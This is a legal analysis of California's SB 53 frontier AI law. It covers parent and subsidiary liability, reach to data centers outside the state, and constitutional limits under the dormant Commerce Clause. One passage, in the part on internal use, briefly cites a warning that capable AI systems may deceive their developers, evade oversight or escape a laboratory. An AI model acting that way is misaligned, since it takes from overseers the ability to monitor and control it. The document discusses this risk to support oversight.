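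If the parent is not a frontier developer, the state may still try to hold it responsible for what its subsidiary did. Courts normally treat the two as separate, even when the parent owns every share, but they can disregard that separation and hold the parent liable for the subsidiary's obligations. This is called "piercing the corporate veil." California courts usually do it under the alter ego doctrine, which applies when a subsidiary has no real existence separate from its parent.

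The state could also argue that the subsidiary acted as the parent's agent, or that the parent broke the law through its own acts.

| Argument | What the state must prove | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Alter ego | The companies are not really separate, and treating them as separate would lead to an unfair result | High, because it usually takes evidence of abuse |
| Agency | The parent has taken over the subsidiary's day-to-day operations | High, but the state need not prove fraud |
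| The parent's own acts | The parent's own people trained the model or initiated its training | Lower if job logs and staff records show who did the work |

The Supreme Court of California's *Mesler v. Bragg Management Co* (1985) sets out both parts of the alter ego test. A worker who lost part of his arm in a bulldozer's engine fan had sued several companies, including his employer's parent. The court explained that piercing the corporate veil makes the parent liable for the particular wrong but leaves the companies separate for other purposes. Under SB 53, the state might therefore collect a subsidiary's penalty from its parent without making the parent write its own safety framework.

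To decide whether a subsidiary is its parent's alter ego, courts look for signs such as mixed bank accounts, shared offices and employees, too little money in the subsidiary and neglect of corporate formalities. Even many such signs may not be enough. In the California Court of Appeal's *Sonora Diamond Corp. v. Superior Court* (2000), a school district had sold land to a gold-mining company, which later stopped making its payments. The district tried to bring the company's Canadian parent into the case. The parent had lent the company about $45 million without interest, security or a written agreement, and the two companies shared some directors. The court still rejected the alter ego claim because it found no evidence of wrongdoing or injustice, and difficulty in collecting a debt was not enough.

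That ruling would make it hard to pierce the veil in Example 1. The parent's laboratory owes all the duties itself, and funding research through a subsidiary is ordinary business. The state would have a better case if the parent had drained the laboratory's bank account after a violation. It might also have a better case in Example 2, because the court listed using a company to "circumvent a statute" among the abuses that can justify piercing. The state would need evidence, such as emails, that the group had divided the training to keep each company under the threshold.

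A creditor of one sister company has an even weaker claim against another sister company. LexPlug's *Roman Catholic Archbishop v. Superior Court* summarizes a 1971 California case about a man who had agreed to buy a dog from a Swiss monastery. The court held that a shared parent organization did not make one body liable for another's debts. Company A in Example 2 could rely on the same principle if the state tried to make it pay for Company B's violations.

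Courts pierced the veil in 27 percent of cases nationally and 33 percent in California, according to a study of cases from 1996 to 2005 cited in FBT Gibbons' *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor*. But these rates don't measure the odds of success against a large AI company. Oh (2010), in *Veil-Piercing*, found that claims succeeded most often when they involved fraud, and that individual shareholders faced a greater risk than corporate groups. Gevurtz, in *Do Courts Get It Right When Piercing The Corporate Veil*, examined more than 300 decisions in favor of piercing. In about three-quarters of them, the court could reasonably have found that the owners had deceived creditors or improperly taken the company's assets. A claim against a well-funded laboratory that keeps proper accounts would not much resemble those cases.

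An agency claim does not require fraud, but it does require an unusual degree of control. In *Sonora Diamond*, the court explained that the parent must go beyond setting general policy and in effect run the subsidiary's daily operations. Parents normally share directors with their subsidiaries and approve large expenses. A parent that schedules every training run, assigns the laboratory's engineers and decides each day what they work on would be much closer to meeting this test.

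### When the parent acts for itself

A parent company is always responsible for its own acts. The leading case is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), available in full on FindLaw. A company called CPC set up a subsidiary to buy a Michigan chemical plant, and the plant polluted the soil and groundwater. The federal government sued CPC under a law that makes anyone who operates a polluting facility pay to clean it up.

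Cannon and Michaels (2003), in *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript*, explain that the parent, CPC, could be liable for the subsidiary's acts if a court pierced the corporate veil, or directly liable if it had operated the plant itself. For direct liability, the US Supreme Court looked at what CPC did at the plant and gave little weight to how closely it controlled the subsidiary. Checking the subsidiary's performance, supervising its budget and setting general policies would not be enough.

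The court also considered managers who worked for both companies. Courts normally presume that these managers are acting for the subsidiary when they do its work. But G.R.D. Williams, CPC's director of environmental affairs, had no job at the subsidiary. A lower court had found that Williams told the subsidiary how to respond to regulators. The justices thought this was enough to raise the question of whether CPC had operated the plant, and sent the case back for a closer look at what Williams had done.

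*Bestfoods* interpreted a federal pollution law, so a California court would not have to apply it to SB 53. But its method suits the definition of a frontier developer, which also depends on what a company has done. The state would ask whether the parent trained the model or initiated the training, not whether it controlled the laboratory in general. An engineer who works only for the parent and starts the laboratory's training runs would resemble Williams. Approving a billion dollars for new chips would look more like ordinary supervision. If the engineer held jobs at both companies, the state would have to show that they were acting for the parent at the time.

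If this argument succeeds, the parent is itself a frontier developer and owes the duties directly. Piercing the corporate veil might only make the parent pay for its subsidiary's violations, so the state would probably investigate the parent's own role first.

### Whether splitting a laboratory is worth it

A group could try to exploit these uncertainties. Belenzon, Lee and Patacconi (2023) argue in *Managing risk in corporate groups* that groups can contain their risks better by putting more of their units into separate companies, at least in countries where courts rarely hold parent companies liable. Suing a parent can be worth the trouble because some of the biggest potential payoffs come from claims that reach a wealthy parent, as Matheson (2009) points out in *The Modern Law of Corporate Groups*.

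But if a laboratory splits into separate companies, each needs its own accounts, contracts and managers. For the separation to be convincing, the parent's researchers could no longer start or direct the subsidiary's runs, which could slow work that depends on constant changes to the model. A company probably wouldn't reorganize its research just to avoid SB 53's modest penalties, but it might do so to avoid disclosing its safety practices or because it expected the penalties to rise.

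Many corporate groups don't face that choice because they already have separate companies for other reasons, as Google does with Google DeepMind. Such a group may benefit from a gap in SB 53 without having structured itself to do so, and it would then be hard to prove that it was trying to evade the law.

The state can also rely on section 5(b) of SB 53, which requires courts to interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. The Legislature's stated aims include giving the government and the public timely and accurate information. A court could use the clause to choose the broader meaning of "initiated", or to treat a release through a sister company as deployment by the laboratory. Using the clause to impose the duties on every affiliate would be much harder, because the Act mentions affiliates only in the revenue test.

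A developer would reply that companies should be able to tell in advance whether they face a penalty. It could also point out that SB 1047 had a clause against avoiding liability through corporate structure, which SB 53 lacks. The Act supports the concern about advance notice, because it requires the Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions each year, to consider whether a company can work out its status before it begins training. That review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" but does not have to cover "deploy", so the problem in Example 3 could remain even if the Legislature adopts every recommendation.

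## Decide whether SB 53 covers work done outside California

SB 53 does not specify where a developer must be located. Its definition of a frontier developer begins with "a person who has trained" a frontier model, without adding "in this state" or "doing business in California". The text reproduced by AGORA does not require a developer to have customers in California, and a catastrophic risk counts wherever the victims would be. New York's similar law has a clause on territory.

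Read literally, the Act would cover a company in Seoul that trained a frontier model in South Korea and never offered it to anyone in California. A California court would be unlikely to accept that reading, because the state's courts presume that a statute does not govern conduct outside California unless there are signs that the Legislature wanted it to. In practice, it is hard to decide what counts as conduct in California when a company's managers are in San Francisco and its computers are in Texas, or when only its customers are in California.

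### What lawyers and legislators expected

*California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025), by the law firm Baker Botts, points out that nothing in the Act expressly limits it to developers based in California. The firm thinks the state will probably apply the Act to companies that sell AI products there, as it applies other laws to businesses with enough contacts in California. That prediction about whom the state will pursue may well be right, but contacts matter mainly to whether a court has power over a company, and a company can have many of them even if the conduct in dispute happens elsewhere. JD Supra's compliance guide, *California SB 53*, sorts companies by computing power and revenue, the only criteria in the Act's definitions.

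Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, took a similar view of the earlier bill. OpenAI had suggested in 2024 that companies would leave California to avoid it. Wiener called this a "tired argument" and replied that the bill would still apply to companies that offered their services to Californians, wherever they were headquartered, according to Fortune (2024). California courts usually give little weight to one legislator's comments, and these were about a bill that never became law. They also concern companies with customers in California, so they don't help decide whether SB 53 covers a model that a company hasn't released.

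The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not discuss developers based elsewhere in its final analysis of SB 53, but people on both sides of the bill seem to have assumed that it would apply to some companies based outside California. The committee listed a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek among its examples of frontier models. The business groups that mentioned DeepSeek complained that the bill left out small developers, not foreign ones. In its letter of support, Anthropic named Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which have their headquarters in London and Washington state, among the laboratories with safety practices like its own, and predicted that the law would hold "all covered models" to that standard. The committee did not consider what applying the bill to such companies would mean for a data center in another state.

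The Act's rule on imminent dangers may also suggest that it covers work outside California. A developer must warn an appropriate authority, which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency "with jurisdiction". That wording fits an incident in Memphis as well as one in Fresno, although the Legislature may have had federal agencies in mind.

### The presumption against extraterritorial reach

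A law is extraterritorial if it governs conduct outside the state that made it. California courts presume that the Legislature did not intend its statutes to be extraterritorial. The presumption concerns what a statute means, so it applies even where the state would have the power to regulate that conduct.

Justice Baxter (1999), in *Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc. v. Superior Court (Pass)*, quotes the rule from a 1916 case about a fisherman who had signed a contract with a California company and was injured while working in Alaska. A state commission awarded him compensation, but the California Supreme Court canceled the award because nothing in the compensation law suggested that it applied to injuries outside the state. California's workers' compensation law now expressly covers some people hired in the state and injured outside it, but SB 53 has no comparable provision.

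However, a court can infer that a law applies elsewhere from its language, purpose, subject matter or history, even if the law doesn't mention territory. This helps the state's argument, because SB 53 is about a technology that companies develop in several places at once. The Legislature wanted to inform the government and the public about risks from the most advanced models, and those risks don't depend on which state the processors are in. The committee expected the Act to give some insight into the whole process "from initial training of a foundation model all the way to post deployment".

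A developer would answer that the Legislature knew all this and still did not specify where the law applies. The clause requiring courts to interpret SB 53 liberally does not settle the question, because it does not address conduct outside California. It could help the state in a close case, but such a general instruction is probably too weak to overcome the presumption on its own.

### How courts decide where conduct took place

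If the presumption applies, a court has to identify the conduct that makes the defendant liable and work out where it happened. Two California Supreme Court decisions show how much can depend on this step.

In *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp* (2011), a Supreme Court of California case, three instructors who taught customers to use Oracle's software sued for overtime pay. Two lived in Colorado and one in Arizona. They worked mainly in their home states, but between 2001 and 2004 they also worked 74, 110 and 20 days in California. Oracle, then headquartered in Redwood Shores, California, had classified them as teachers, who had no right to overtime.

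The court applied California's overtime law to the full days and weeks the instructors worked in the state, even though they lived elsewhere. Their claim for work in other states relied instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over business practices that break other laws, in this case the federal overtime law. The court found no sign that the Legislature had meant the Unfair Competition Law to apply outside California, so the presumption applied in full.

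The instructors pointed out that Oracle's decision not to pay them overtime was made mainly at its California headquarters. The court held that this was not enough, because adopting a mistaken pay policy is not illegal in itself and an employer breaks the law only when it fails to pay overtime that is due. The court left open the possibility that the law would apply if Oracle had paid the wages from California, but the two sides' agreed facts did not cover where payment took place.

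*Diamond Multimedia* reached the opposite result. The company made computer graphics products in San Jose. Its investors alleged that it and its executives had used false statements to raise its share price. A California statute makes it unlawful for anyone "in this state" to make such statements to persuade others to trade. The company argued that only investors who had traded in California could sue.

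Five of the seven justices disagreed. They read the statute as regulating the manipulation, which had happened in California, rather than the investors' own trades. Baxter reasoned that someone makes a statement in California if they are there when they make it or if they deliberately spread it there. The presumption therefore did not bar the claims, just as it does not bar people in other states from suing a California manufacturer over a defective product. Justice Janice Rogers Brown dissented, quoting a drafter of the statute who had wanted to protect California investors while recognizing that "California cannot rule the United States". A developer challenging SB 53 might quote that phrase, although it comes from a dissent.

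The two rulings are consistent. Oracle's managers made a decision in California that was not itself the violation, whereas the false statements that Diamond Multimedia's managers allegedly made there were the violation.

Unlike SB 53, the securities statute contained the words "in this state". The presumption would in effect add those words to SB 53, and the state and the developer would then argue about which conduct the words apply to.

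### Training in Texas is not the violation

Suppose a company in San Francisco trains a frontier model in Texas and then fails to publish its safety framework. The company violates SB 53 by failing to publish, and the people who should have approved and published the framework are in San Francisco. The training run in Texas makes the company a frontier developer but doesn't itself violate SB 53.

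The developer's best reply may be the fisherman's case, where the court looked to the injury in Alaska even though the employer was a California company and the fisherman had a California contract. The developer could argue that its training run is like the injury because there would be no duty to publish without it. But the employer had to pay because of the injury, while SB 53 imposes no penalty for training a model. In *Diamond Multimedia*, the court allowed claims over trades in other states, even though investors could not have recovered any money without trading. The state therefore seems to have the better argument when the company that failed to publish is in California.

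The answer may differ between duties. In *Sullivan*, the court allowed the instructors' claims against Oracle for work in California and rejected their claims for work elsewhere, though the employer and the employees were the same. It did not ask whether Oracle as a whole came under California law. A court that followed this approach would consider each of SB 53's duties separately.

| Required act | Where a San Francisco developer performs it | Out-of-state activity it concerns |
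|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and update a safety framework | At headquarters, where staff draft and approve it | Training, storage and use of the company's models at every site |
| Follow the framework | Wherever each promised measure has to happen, including data centers | Protection of model weights, safety tests and limits on access |
| Publish a transparency report | At headquarters, before or at deployment | The training and testing that came before |
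| Send summaries of risk from internal use | From headquarters to the Office of Emergency Services | Use of the company's own models on processors in other states |
| Report a critical safety incident | From headquarters to the Office of Emergency Services, or to another authority if the danger is imminent | Events at any site where the company keeps or runs a model |
| Make no false statement about catastrophic risk | Wherever the speaker is, or deliberately spreads the statement | The actual state of models and safeguards elsewhere |
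| Keep any text removed from published documents for five years | Wherever the company keeps its records | Usually none, unless the records are on servers elsewhere |

### Publishing and reporting

A developer in San Francisco can publish and report everything the Act requires without using the computers in Texas. It should matter little if the website's servers are in Virginia, because the Act requires the developer to publish and does not regulate the company that hosts the site. *Sullivan* offers some support for treating a failure to act as happening where the company should have acted, since the court thought California law might apply if Oracle had underpaid its instructors from California.

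Oracle also argued that Colorado and Arizona had an interest in protecting businesses from California's stricter overtime rules. The court answered that neither state had a legitimate interest in shielding Oracle from those rules for work done in California. By the same reasoning, Texas would have trouble arguing that its more lenient rules excuse a San Francisco company from filing a report with a California agency.

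Incident reports are slightly harder because it may be unclear when the developer discovered the incident. A technician in Memphis who works for the data center's owner might notice the problem first, and the developer may not know about it until the owner calls. But if headquarters learned of the incident and sent no report within 15 days, the omission took place in California even though the incident happened elsewhere.

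Of SB 53's duties, the ban on false statements most resembles the one in *Diamond Multimedia*. An executive in San Francisco who knowingly gives a false account of the safeguards in a Texas data center makes the statement in California. The state would need evidence from Texas to prove the statement false, but that would not move the violation outside California. SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would protect an executive who had relied on a careful but mistaken report from the site.

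### Following the framework in a distant data center

Of all the duties in SB 53, the requirement that large frontier developers follow their own frameworks reaches furthest into data centers in other states. The clearest example is the security of unreleased model weights. During training, the weights are normally stored close to the processors, so a promise to protect them largely concerns what happens at the data center.

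Suppose a developer promises in its framework that two employees will approve every copy of an unreleased model's weights, but a technician at a data center in Tennessee makes a copy with only one approval. The developer would compare its case to *Sullivan*. It would argue that its managers in San Francisco may have set up a careless system, but that SB 53 does not punish carelessness alone. On this view, the company broke its framework only when the technician made the copy in Tennessee.

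The state could first look for a breach in California. SB 53 also requires the framework to cover the internal governance that ensures the company keeps its promises. If the framework assigns a San Francisco team to check every copy and the team never does, the company has broken that promise in California. The same is true if engineers there control access to the weights remotely and grant it without the second approval. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. If managers at headquarters skip a promised review, then, unlike in *Sullivan*, the decision itself is the violation.

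If the only breach happened in Tennessee, California would have to persuade the court that the Legislature meant the duty to apply there, and it would have a reasonable argument. The main known sites of the largest developers are all outside California, so if the duty stopped at the state line, a developer could publish a promise to protect its weights and then ignore it almost everywhere it keeps them. The Legislature is unlikely to have wanted that result, since it listed the theft of unreleased weights among the framework's topics. But this is an inference, and a court that wanted clearer text could reject it.

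The state can also point out that the developer wrote the promise, so California would be holding the company to the company's own security rules rather than imposing state rules on a building in Tennessee. That makes the result look fairer and less surprising, but it does not fully rebut the presumption, which concerns what the Legislature intended.

A developer might try to avoid the problem by writing a framework that covers only its work in California. This would probably fail, because SB 53 requires a framework that "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models", with no exception for models trained or stored elsewhere. If the company left those models out, it could be violating the duty to publish a compliant framework, and it would have committed that violation at its headquarters. Vague language would be safer for the developer, because if it promises only "appropriate"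 security at its data centers, the state has little to enforce, in California or elsewhere.

The state may have an easier case if the company says it follows its framework while knowing that the Tennessee site does not. It could sue over the false statement, which the company made in California, and use the breach in Tennessee as evidence. The Attorney General would therefore probably want to include a false-statement claim in any case about a distant data center.

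### Developers based outside California

The state loses many of these advantages if the developer's headquarters are also outside California, in Texas or London for example. Customers may then be the developer's main tie to California, and how much that tie helps the state depends on the duty involved.

They help most with the transparency report. The developer owes the report when it deploys a model, and offering one to a business in Los Angeles is at least partly an act in California. The state could argue that the developer had no right to deploy the model there without publishing the report. This is the situation that Wiener and Baker Botts seem to have had in mind. False statements may also be within reach if the company aims them at California customers, since the court in *Diamond Multimedia* included statements that someone deliberately spreads in the state. (It was interpreting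 a different law, so the comparison is useful but not binding.)

The duty to publish a framework is less certain. A Texas company writes and publishes the document in Texas, and SB 53 does not make the duty depend on a sale. The state would have to argue that a developer offering powerful models to Californians owes them an account of how it manages the risks, which fits the Act's purpose. Requiring a Texas company to follow the framework at a data center in Texas would be much harder to justify, because the promise, the people and the breach would all be outside California.

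Incident reports are an intermediate case. They go to a California agency, but that can't be enough by itself, or the Legislature could regulate anyone in the world by requiring them to report to a state agency. The case for covering them is stronger if Californians use the model involved or if the incident injured someone in the state.

California would have very little basis for arguing that SB 53 applies to a developer that blocks users in the state and has no staff there. Few large companies would give up such a big market to avoid the law, but a laboratory that does not sell anything yet might lose nothing by staying out of California.

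SB 53's whistleblower protection raises the same question for employees who work outside California.

### Internal use

A developer can use its own model inside the company without selling it to anyone. Neither Wiener's answer about companies that serve Californians nor Baker Botts' prediction about companies that sell AI products in the state applies to that use.

This matters less for a developer based in San Francisco, because the duty has several connections to California even without any customers. The developer's researchers may use an unreleased model from their desks in California to write code or run experiments, even if the processors are in Texas. Its managers decide in California how widely to use the model, and the company sends its summaries to the Office of Emergency Services from there.

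It is harder to determine where work happens when AI agents do most of it. A researcher in San Francisco could start hundreds of copies of a model on Texas servers and leave them running for days. The company could then argue that it is using the model in Texas. But the state would be punishing the company for failing to send the summary, so a court might not need to decide where the agents are working.

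The July 2025 version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of risk from internal use on their own websites, on a schedule they set themselves, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final version instead requires them to send a confidential summary to a California agency. This links the duty more clearly to the state, because developers must now send something there. As with incident reports, though, the link is weak if nothing else ties the developer to California.

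The presumption should protect a London laboratory that uses a powerful model only for its own research and has no staff or customers in California. But if the laboratory also sells an older, weaker model to Californians and is a large frontier developer, SB 53 read literally requires it to send summaries covering all its frontier models, including the one it never releases. A court that considered each duty separately could decide that selling one model does not give California authority over research on another.

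The state would have to rely on SB 53's purpose. The committee defended the duty partly by citing a warning from the expert group Newsom convened that sufficiently capable systems may learn to deceive their developers and get around oversight. That can happen before release, and a model that escaped from a London laboratory could harm people in California. But so could a model that escaped from any other laboratory in the world, including one with no connection to the state. If possible harm to Californians were enough, the presumption would place no limit on SB 53, so a court would probably want some further link, such as California staff who use the unreleased model or take part in the decision to use it.

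The Act requires a summary of "any assessment", which could mean that a developer whose laboratory has done no assessments does not have to provide one. That reading would not help a large developer that must comply with the Act in full, because its framework has to describe how it assesses and manages risk from internal use. If the framework promises assessments and the laboratory does not carry them out, the developer has not followed its framework. But if the laboratory is abroad, the state would again have to make the difficult argument that a company must follow its framework outside California.

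### No agency has settled the question

The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs an online portal for incident reports and summaries of internal use. Its page linking to the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, mostly repeats the statute and gives no guidance about developers or data centers outside California. Under SB 53, Cal OES can make regulations recognizing a federal reporting standard as equivalent to California's, which would let a developer follow the federal standard instead, but it cannot decide which companies the Act covers.

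An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation. Legislators removed that power before the final vote. The Attorney General can still take a position on whether the law covers work done outside California by choosing whom to sue, but a court would not have to agree.

The Department of Technology has a better opportunity to raise the issue in its annual recommendations on the definitions. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* advises developers to watch this process because the scope of the law could change. The November 2026 Carnegie report by Ziosi and others treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

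SB 53 requires the department to consider factors that include how simple the definitions are to apply and whether outsiders can check if a company meets them. Location is not among the listed factors. The department could still recommend adding it to the definition of a frontier developer, and a clear rule about offices, customers or training sites would make the definition easier to check. But the review is meant to keep the definitions up to date with technology and accepted standards, so the department may well leave the question of location to the Legislature.

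## Test the rule against the US Constitution and federal law

Suppose a San Francisco company trains a frontier model in a Texas data center and uses it only inside the company. The company earns more than $500 million a year from older models, so it is a large frontier developer. It does not have to publish a transparency report on the new model because it never deploys the model, but it has all the other duties of a large frontier developer.

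Suppose also that a court has decided that SB 53 covers all of this, despite the presumption that California statutes do not apply outside the state. The company can still argue that the US Constitution bars California from regulating a training run in Texas. If it wins that argument, the Legislature cannot fix the problem by writing a clearer statute.

### What the dormant Commerce Clause forbids

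The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Since the early nineteenth century, courts have inferred from this power unstated limits on what the states may do. Lawyers call these limits the dormant Commerce Clause.

Paul Mezzina, one of three appellate lawyers interviewed for a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, divides the doctrine into three parts:

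- Discrimination: a state may not favor its own businesses over those of other states. New Jersey could not close its landfills to other states' garbage, and Hawaii could not give a tax break only to liquor made from Hawaiian produce.
- Direct control: a state may not regulate commerce that takes place in another state. Lawyers disagree about how much of this rule is left.
- Excessive burden: a state may not burden interstate commerce far more than the law's local benefits justify. Courts call this comparison Pike balancing, after *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).

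(The interview is an investor's publication. a16z, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has money in AI companies and holds that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses. The lawyers were fairly careful to mark what the courts have not settled.)

A claim by the company that SB 53 discriminates against out-of-state businesses would fail. The law treats the company the same whether it trains in Texas or in Fresno, and several of the developers most clearly covered are California companies. In *Hal 9000 "among the Several States"*, a post for Vanderbilt, law student Farlow is skeptical of state AI laws but finds that none of the important ones treats out-of-state businesses worse. A law can be valid even if it mostly burdens out-of-state companies. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the US Supreme Court upheld Maryland's ban on oil producers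 running gas stations in the state, although Exxon complained that only interstate companies bore the burden.

### What the pork case decided

The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had passed Proposition 12, which bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs, or their offspring, if the breeding pigs were kept in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around. California imports almost all its pork, so nearly all the farmers who would have to change their barns were in other states.

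The pork producers argued that California was in practice controlling farms elsewhere, and that the costs to those farms outweighed any benefit to Californians. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments and upheld the law.

The justices unanimously rejected the first argument. The producers relied on older cases, especially *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), which contains broad language against state laws with the "practical effect" of controlling conduct elsewhere. Justice Gorsuch answered that "many (maybe most) state laws" have such effects, so the effects alone cannot make a law invalid. Some writing about AI, including Farlow's post, still applies *Healy*'s broad language without addressing *Ross*, so its conclusions about out-of-state effects are unreliable.

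The justices split on costs and benefits. Three of them thought courts are not equipped to weigh things as different as farmers' expenses and voters' moral views. Four, including two of those three, thought the producers had not shown a serious enough burden, because the Constitution does not protect a company's preferred way of operating. Goldsmith and Volokh (2023), in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, argue that lower courts must follow the four-justice opinion because, when no single explanation has a majority, the narrowest one that supports the result usually controls. Mezzina is less sure, since five justices seem to have disagreed with that opinion. Either way, a majority of the Court preserved Pike balancing.

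It is harder to say how much of the rule against direct control is left. Goldsmith and Volokh read *Ross* as abolishing it as a separate test, leaving only discrimination and excessive burden. Mezzina thinks *Ross* protects a state that regulates a sale within its borders but not necessarily one that regulates an out-of-state farm. He thinks a California law against inhumanely raising pigs whose meat later reached the state would still raise serious questions, because it would be aimed at what happens in Iowa. Allon Kedem, another of the lawyers, adds that a state that actually regulates conduct elsewhere could not safely defend its rule by pointing to the company's employees in the state.

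Kedem's example is uncomfortably close to the test case. In *Ross*, California could point to a sale in the state. The San Francisco company does not sell its new model to anyone, so California needs some other in-state act to regulate. Most of SB 53's duties involve such an act, because the company writes its framework and sends its reports from headquarters, but the duty to follow the framework in the Texas data center does not.

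*Ross* also gives California some support. When Gorsuch discussed *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which the Court had refused to enforce an Illinois law on company takeovers, he stressed that the law regulated transactions outside Illinois by people with no connection to that state. A company that runs its business from San Francisco does have a connection to California.

### Rulings on out-of-state sales, waste and prices

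Two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, are closer to the test case than *Ross*. Both went against California. They bind California's federal trial courts, where a developer would probably bring its own challenge, but the state's courts treat them only as persuasive.

*Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015) concerned a California law that gave artists 5 percent of the price when their work was resold. The law covered sales in California and sales elsewhere by California residents. The court imagined a Californian with a second home in New York who buys a sculpture there from a North Dakota artist and later sells it to a friend in New York. She would owe the royalty even though the artist, the sculpture and the buyer had no connection to California. An eleven-judge panel held that the state could not regulate such out-of-state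 sales and struck down the clause that covered them.

The reasoning relied on *Healy*, so *Ross* has weakened it. But a federal trial judge in California must still follow a Ninth Circuit decision unless it is clearly irreconcilable with a later Supreme Court ruling. This decision may not be clearly irreconcilable with *Ross*, because the royalty was a direct charge on a sale in New York, which is more than a practical effect. The state's best response is that the sellers lived in California, whereas the people in *Edgar* had no tie to Illinois. It is unclear which argument would win.

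The company in the test case would want to rely on *Sam Francis* because the court did not think a seller's living in California was enough for the state's art law to apply. But the case is a poor comparison for SB 53's publishing and reporting requirements. The art law required a payment because of a sale in another state, and the seller's home was the only link to California. SB 53 requires the company to write and send documents, which its employees do in San Francisco. If the company rents the Texas computers, the rental is interstate commerce, but SB 53 does not regulate its price or terms.

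In *Daniels Sharpsmart v. Smith* (2018), a company collected medical waste in California and sent some of it to Kentucky and Indiana, where it treated the waste by methods those states allowed. California required such waste to be incinerated, and its health officials said the rule applied wherever the waste ended up. The Ninth Circuit upheld an order that temporarily stopped the officials from enforcing the rule outside the state. The court thought the officials were probably violating the dormant Commerce Clause, even though the waste came from California.

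*Sharpsmart* probably has a better chance of surviving *Ross* than *Sam Francis* does, at least if Mezzina is right about what *Ross* left open. The officials were regulating how a company treated waste in Kentucky, much as the imaginary law would regulate how a farmer raises pigs in Iowa, and were not setting conditions for a sale in California. But if Goldsmith and Volokh are right that no separate rule against direct control exists, *Sharpsmart* loses its basis, because the company would have had to show discrimination or an excessive burden.

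A disclosure duty works differently from the incineration rule, which required the waste company to do something that Kentucky did not. SB 53 does not dictate how the AI company trains its model, and it does not forbid anything in Texas that Texas permits. But suppose a technician in Texas copies the model's weights without the two approvals that the company promised in its framework. If California seeks a penalty for that, it is penalizing a security practice in another state, which looks much more like *Sharpsmart*.

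The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, dealt with a similar problem after *Ross*. Minnesota had barred generic drug makers from excessively raising the price of drugs sold to people in the state, even if the manufacturer had sold them to a wholesaler elsewhere. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), the court kept the law on hold because it would control the price of sales made entirely outside Minnesota.

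So the rule against direct control still exists after *Ross*, but the Minnesota case does not show that it extends much beyond prices, which SB 53 does not regulate. The Supreme Court had struck down laws that tied the price of liquor in one state to its price in others, and Kedem notes that those rulings are still good law. He also reads the *Ross* majority as suggesting, without quite deciding, that price rules of this type are the only laws that automatically fail.

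| Case | Link to the regulating state | What the state controlled elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ross* (2023) | Pork sold in California | Nothing directly, though farmers had to change their methods to keep selling there | Upheld |
| *Sam Francis* (2015) | Seller lived in California | A royalty on a sale in another state | Struck down |
| *Sharpsmart* (2018) | Waste came from California | How a company treated the waste | Temporarily blocked |
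| *Ellison* (2025) | Drugs reached buyers in Minnesota | The price of sales between companies in other states | Temporarily blocked |

Under these cases, California should be able to make the company publish a framework that covers the Texas model and submit its summaries and incident reports. A claim that an executive in San Francisco lied about the Texas safeguards seems equally likely to survive a constitutional challenge. It is uncertain whether California could penalize a breach of the framework that happened only in Texas. The state would argue that the company wrote its own commitments and is free to change them. No case in the table involved a rule that the defendant had written for itself, so a court would have to decide how much that matters.

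### Other limits on a state's reach

The company would probably not rely on the dormant Commerce Clause alone. *Ross* mentions that the Constitution may limit one state's power over another in other ways. *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality*, a law review article on what *Ross* left unsettled, lists the clauses that various justices have suggested, including the Due Process Clause, the Privileges and Immunities Clause and the Full Faith and Credit Clause. Apart from Pike balancing, courts have never used any of the suggested grounds to strike down a law like Proposition 12.

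Due process, the most developed of them, stops a state from punishing someone for conduct with which the state has no valid connection. William Jay, the third lawyer in the a16z interview, gives the example of Idaho fining a Virginian for drinking a pint in England. California has a much stronger connection to a company based in the state.

A narrower due process argument concerns punishment. States may not award punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, for conduct that was lawful in the state where it happened, but they have much more freedom to impose ordinary civil liability for it. A civil penalty under SB 53 falls between the two. If Texas law allows a technician to copy model weights with one approval, the company could say that California is punishing lawful conduct in Texas. California would reply that the penalty is for breaking a published commitment. The company's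 argument seems better as a reason to limit the size of a penalty than as a reason to cancel the duty.

### Whether the burden is excessive

*The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality* predicts that Pike balancing will remain the main limit on how far a state can apply its policies beyond its borders. The test favors the state, because a law fails only if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive in relation to its local benefits. Mezzina says that courts mostly look for red flags. His example is an Iowa ban on 65-foot trailers, which were standard in the neighboring states. Trucking companies had to drive around Iowa or move their cargo to smaller trucks at the border. The Supreme Court found that the longer trailers were no more dangerous than the 55-foot ones Iowa allowed, so the ban disrupted trucking while adding almost no safety.

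SB 53 does not disrupt the training run in Texas in any comparable way. Each year, the company reviews its framework and normally sends four summaries, and it reports any incidents. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), an Institute for Law & AI analysis, reports that xAI complies through a bare-bones framework describing its practices in general terms. If such a framework is enough, the work might take a small team a few weeks.

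xAI's framework also weakens the state's case that the law benefits Californians. A vague document gives them little protection, and a company could argue that the local benefit is largely symbolic. The summaries of internal use are easier to defend, because a public agency learns from them about risks that nobody outside the company could otherwise see. The Hugging Face break-in is also good evidence that internal use can cause harm, though the company could point out that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it.

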